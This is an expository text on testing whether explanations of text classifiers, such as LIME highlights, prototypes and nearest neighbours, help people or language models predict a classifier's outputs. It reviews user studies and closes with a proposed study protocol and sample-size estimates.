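An explanation that helps people understand the classifier should make them better at guessing its predictions for other texts. Tests that delete words or retrain classifiers can't show whether an explanation helps in this way, because they involve no readers. In a forward test, people study some texts with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then guess its predictions for new texts. In a counterfactual test, they see one text with its prediction and explanation, then guess the prediction for an altered copy.

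The classifier described earlier labels the sleeping-man pair a contradiction because of "sleeping" alone. An altered pair could keep the hypothesis, "The man is sleeping", but change the premise to "A man naps on a park bench". The correct label would then be entailment, and most people would expect the classifier to output it. Someone who had seen only "sleeping" highlighted might correctly guess that the classifier would still output contradiction. Highlights on both "inspects" and "sleeping" would encourage the wrong guess, entailment.

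### What a gain in accuracy shows

Such a test measures how much more accurately people predict the model's output with explanations than without them. If nothing else differs between the two conditions, a gain too large to be due to chance must come from the explanations. A gain doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, and neither do better decisions. If there is no gain, the explanations may still contain information that people failed to use.

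Trust is much weaker evidence of understanding than correct prediction. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found that people followed a classifier's advice more often when the display highlighted random words. Satisfaction is also weak evidence because it depends on how an explanation looks. So is agreement with the model, since a person can accept every prediction without knowing anything about the classifier. Better decisions, which Sun calls utility, are a legitimate goal, but people can also reach them by blindly following an accurate classifier.

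Prediction tests can also go wrong if people see an explanation of the same output they have to guess, because it may reveal the answer. For the CIFAR-10 images mentioned earlier, copying the nearest neighbour's label would give a score of 88%. *Proto-lm* (2023) reports that prototype examples helped annotators reproduce a language model's outputs more often than a random baseline did, but the annotators saw explanations of the outputs they had to reproduce.

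People can also score well by giving the correct label, because most classifiers are usually right. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested concept-based explanations with 20 texts from each of two datasets, on which every method was 80% to 90% accurate. Someone who ignored the explanations and labelled every text correctly would have predicted 80% to 90% of the outputs.

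### LIME and prototypes, tested on students

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes an experiment designed to avoid these problems. It collected 2,166 guesses from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One classifier, a Bi-LSTM, labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other, a small neural network, predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

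In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and guessed its predictions for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and guessed again. In the counterfactual test, they guessed the predictions for altered inputs before and after seeing explanations of the original predictions. The classifier was wrong on half the inputs, and half of the alterations changed its prediction.

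Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested Anchor, which finds words that nearly guarantee the prediction, and a "decision boundary" method, which shows edits that lead to the opposite prediction. They also tested a prototype network and a combination of all four methods. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two result columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

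| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

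On film reviews, no method clearly helped. LIME's interval runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 10.6, so the data are consistent with its explanations being either useless or fairly useful. In the table, only LIME on income data (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) have statistically significant results. With 20 comparisons, we would expect one such result by chance, so neither is firm.

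The prototype result comes closest to testing nearest neighbours, but the prototypes decide the classification, so the result is more relevant to classifying by a vote among neighbours than to retrieving neighbours for an ordinary classifier. The students saw every example and test input twice, and no group repeated the task without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains. In the forward test, students couldn't look back at the examples while guessing, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

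Two reviews show when LIME helped. The classifier called "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment". An altered version of the review kept both words, and the prediction stayed positive. Among students who saw LIME or prototypes, correct guesses rose from three of six to five of six. For another positive review, LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 in absolute value. Changing three of these words made the prediction negative, which could not be expected from such small weights.

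Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78, although it improved students' accuracy at predicting the model by only one percentage point. For these reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, so the ratings were of little use for identifying helpful explanations.

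### Examples against highlights in assisted decisions

Most people who see an explanation at work have to make their own decision, and several experiments measure how good that decision is. Lai and Tan measured accuracy on the task and how often people followed the classifier, but not whether people could predict its decisions. Each condition had 80 participants, recruited online, who each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The classifier, a linear model, was right 87% of the time, while people without help were right 51.1% of the time.

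When participants could not see the classifier's predictions, highlights improved their accuracy slightly, but showing them the most similar genuine and deceptive reviews made no significant difference. When they could see the predictions, their accuracy was 61.9% without explanations, 69.7% with similar reviews and 72.5% with highlights.

The advantage of highlights came almost entirely from people following the classifier more often. With highlights, they followed it on 78.7% of reviews. If they had followed it that often without knowing which predictions were right, their accuracy would have been 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or 71.2%, which is close to the 72.5% observed. Random highlights also made people follow the classifier more often, on 73.4% of reviews. With the real highlights, people did not follow correct advice significantly more often than wrong advice.

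Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured participants' accuracy and their reliance on a model's wrong advice. Half of the 26 participants guessed people's professions from short biographies, and the other half judged incomes from tabular data. The advice came from random forests, which combine many decision trees. Participants first decided alone, then saw the advice with either LIME or the two nearest training examples. Each example was shown with its true label and the model's prediction.

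For biographies, accuracy was 60.0% without help, 64.4% with LIME and 71.2% with neighbours. When participants were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept the right answer in 15 of 20 cases with neighbours and 7 of 17 with LIME. LIME did better when participants were wrong at first and the advice was right. They switched to the right answer in 13 of 18 cases with LIME and 14 of 24 with neighbours.

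The neighbours' advantage therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues chose biographies so that 37.5% of the advice was wrong, but the model's normal error rate was 24.6%. At that rate, if people responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the study, their accuracy would be about 76% with neighbours and 73% with LIME. The model alone scored 75.4%, so people shown neighbours would hardly improve on it.

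Participants became suspicious when the model had misclassified both neighbours. It had done so in ten of the biography cases with wrong advice, and never when the advice was right. Participants ended up with the right answer in nine of those ten cases, which is a further reason to show the classifier's own prediction beside each neighbour's label. But LIME gave participants no comparable information about past errors, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of showing examples instead of highlights. It also had no condition with advice but no explanation, and it selected neighbours using word counts rather than a transformer's embeddings.

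### Choosing more typical neighbours

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people to judge a network's predictions for images of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script they were not expected to know. Half of the predictions were wrong. Each image came with three training examples. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw examples chosen by a method that uses LIME to find the image regions typical of each class.

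On a five-point scale of correctness, the second group rated wrong predictions 2.49 and the first group rated them 2.83. Ratings of correct predictions were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. The second group also spent about 13 seconds per image, compared with 16 for the first. Trust, satisfaction and the perceived helpfulness of the explanations didn't differ significantly, so a survey of participants' opinions alone would have missed the improvement.

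Ford and Keane tested whether people could spot the network's errors rather than predict its output, and they had no group without explanations. Their method also ranks training images by how close they are to the typical image of the predicted class, using a formula that doesn't include the input. The examples therefore show what the predicted class normally looks like, which makes a mistake easier to see but reveals less about how the network represents this input. For text, a display could include one typical example of the predicted class, labelled as such, beside the input's actual nearest neighbours.

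### Language models in place of people

Because user studies are expensive, some researchers now ask language models, instead of people, to predict a classifier's outputs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this on transformer classifiers for six text datasets. The observers, language models with up to 15 billion parameters, saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and then guessed its predictions for 20 new texts. The classifiers were wrong on about half the texts. The main observer did significantly better with LIME than without, but the gain was small. Two other observers gave similar results, while a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite pattern.

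The observers seem to have classified most texts themselves. Given only the task description and class names, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. An observer that always gave the correct label would score 0.5, so a score of 0.7 means that it also reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. It can do this without any information about the classifier, by making the same mistakes. Instructions to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

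Hiding the class names creates another problem, because an explanation can score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0" and added a useless explanation that only gave the hidden name. It beat every real concept-based explanation. Highlighted words can also reveal names. An observer who sees "dentistry" highlighted for Class_0 can work out which profession the label stands for.

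An explanation can also improve predictions by giving information about the task instead of the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked a language model to predict how other language models would answer questions about a passage. Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and about other models by 18.2 points on average, so most of the benefit was not specific to Llama. Naming the most important word had almost no effect, while quoting the most important sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. The models tested were not classifiers, but the result suggests showing highlighted words in their full sentence.

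The size of the gain also depends on the observer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), explanations raised a weaker observer's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, partly because the stronger observer needed less help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adjust for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

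normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised gain is the share of observers' prediction errors that the explanations remove. Raising accuracy from 80% to 84% removes a fifth of the errors, so the gain is 0.2. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 0.11 to 0.37 when language models explained their own answers, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to guess wrong.

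### A protocol for a small study

The following design tests neighbours and LIME highlights together on an NLI classifier:

1. Choose 16 study pairs and 32 test pairs that were not used in training. The classifier should be wrong on half of each set, with its predictions spread evenly over the three classes.
2. Write a natural altered copy of 16 of the test pairs, and use these copies in place of the originals. Include equal numbers of copies that the classifier gets right and wrong, and make half of the edits change its prediction.
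3. Assign each participant at random to one of three groups. All groups see the study pairs with their correct labels and the classifier's predictions. The first group sees nothing else. The second also sees four nearest neighbours and the LIME highlights for each pair. The third sees four random training examples and random highlights in the same layout.
4. Ask for the classifier's prediction on every test pair, without explanations or feedback. For an altered pair, show the original with its prediction and the group's usual display. Let participants look back at the study pairs.
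5. Compare the groups' accuracy, separately for pairs that the classifier gets right and wrong. Compute confidence intervals by resampling both participants and test pairs.

The third group is needed because neighbours are extra labelled texts, which may teach people about the task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a finer version of this control for time-series data, with heatmaps that overlap the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. If the second group does better than the third, further groups can test neighbours and highlights separately.

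A study of this kind needs more people than Hase and Bansal had. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% requires about 1,500 independent answers per group, or 47 people giving 32 answers each. Detecting a rise to 70% requires only about 350 answers per group. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so the real numbers should be higher. A language model can help find unclear instructions beforehand, but its score cannot replace the participants' scores.

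The separate scores in the last step matter because explanations may only make people more suspicious of the classifier. Suppose people's accuracy rises from 25% to 45% on the classifier's errors and falls from 90% to 85% on its correct predictions. The average rises from 57.5% to 65%, so people have become better at telling errors from correct predictions. If accuracy on the correct predictions instead fell to 70%, the average would stay at 57.5%, and people would only be guessing more often that the classifier was wrong.
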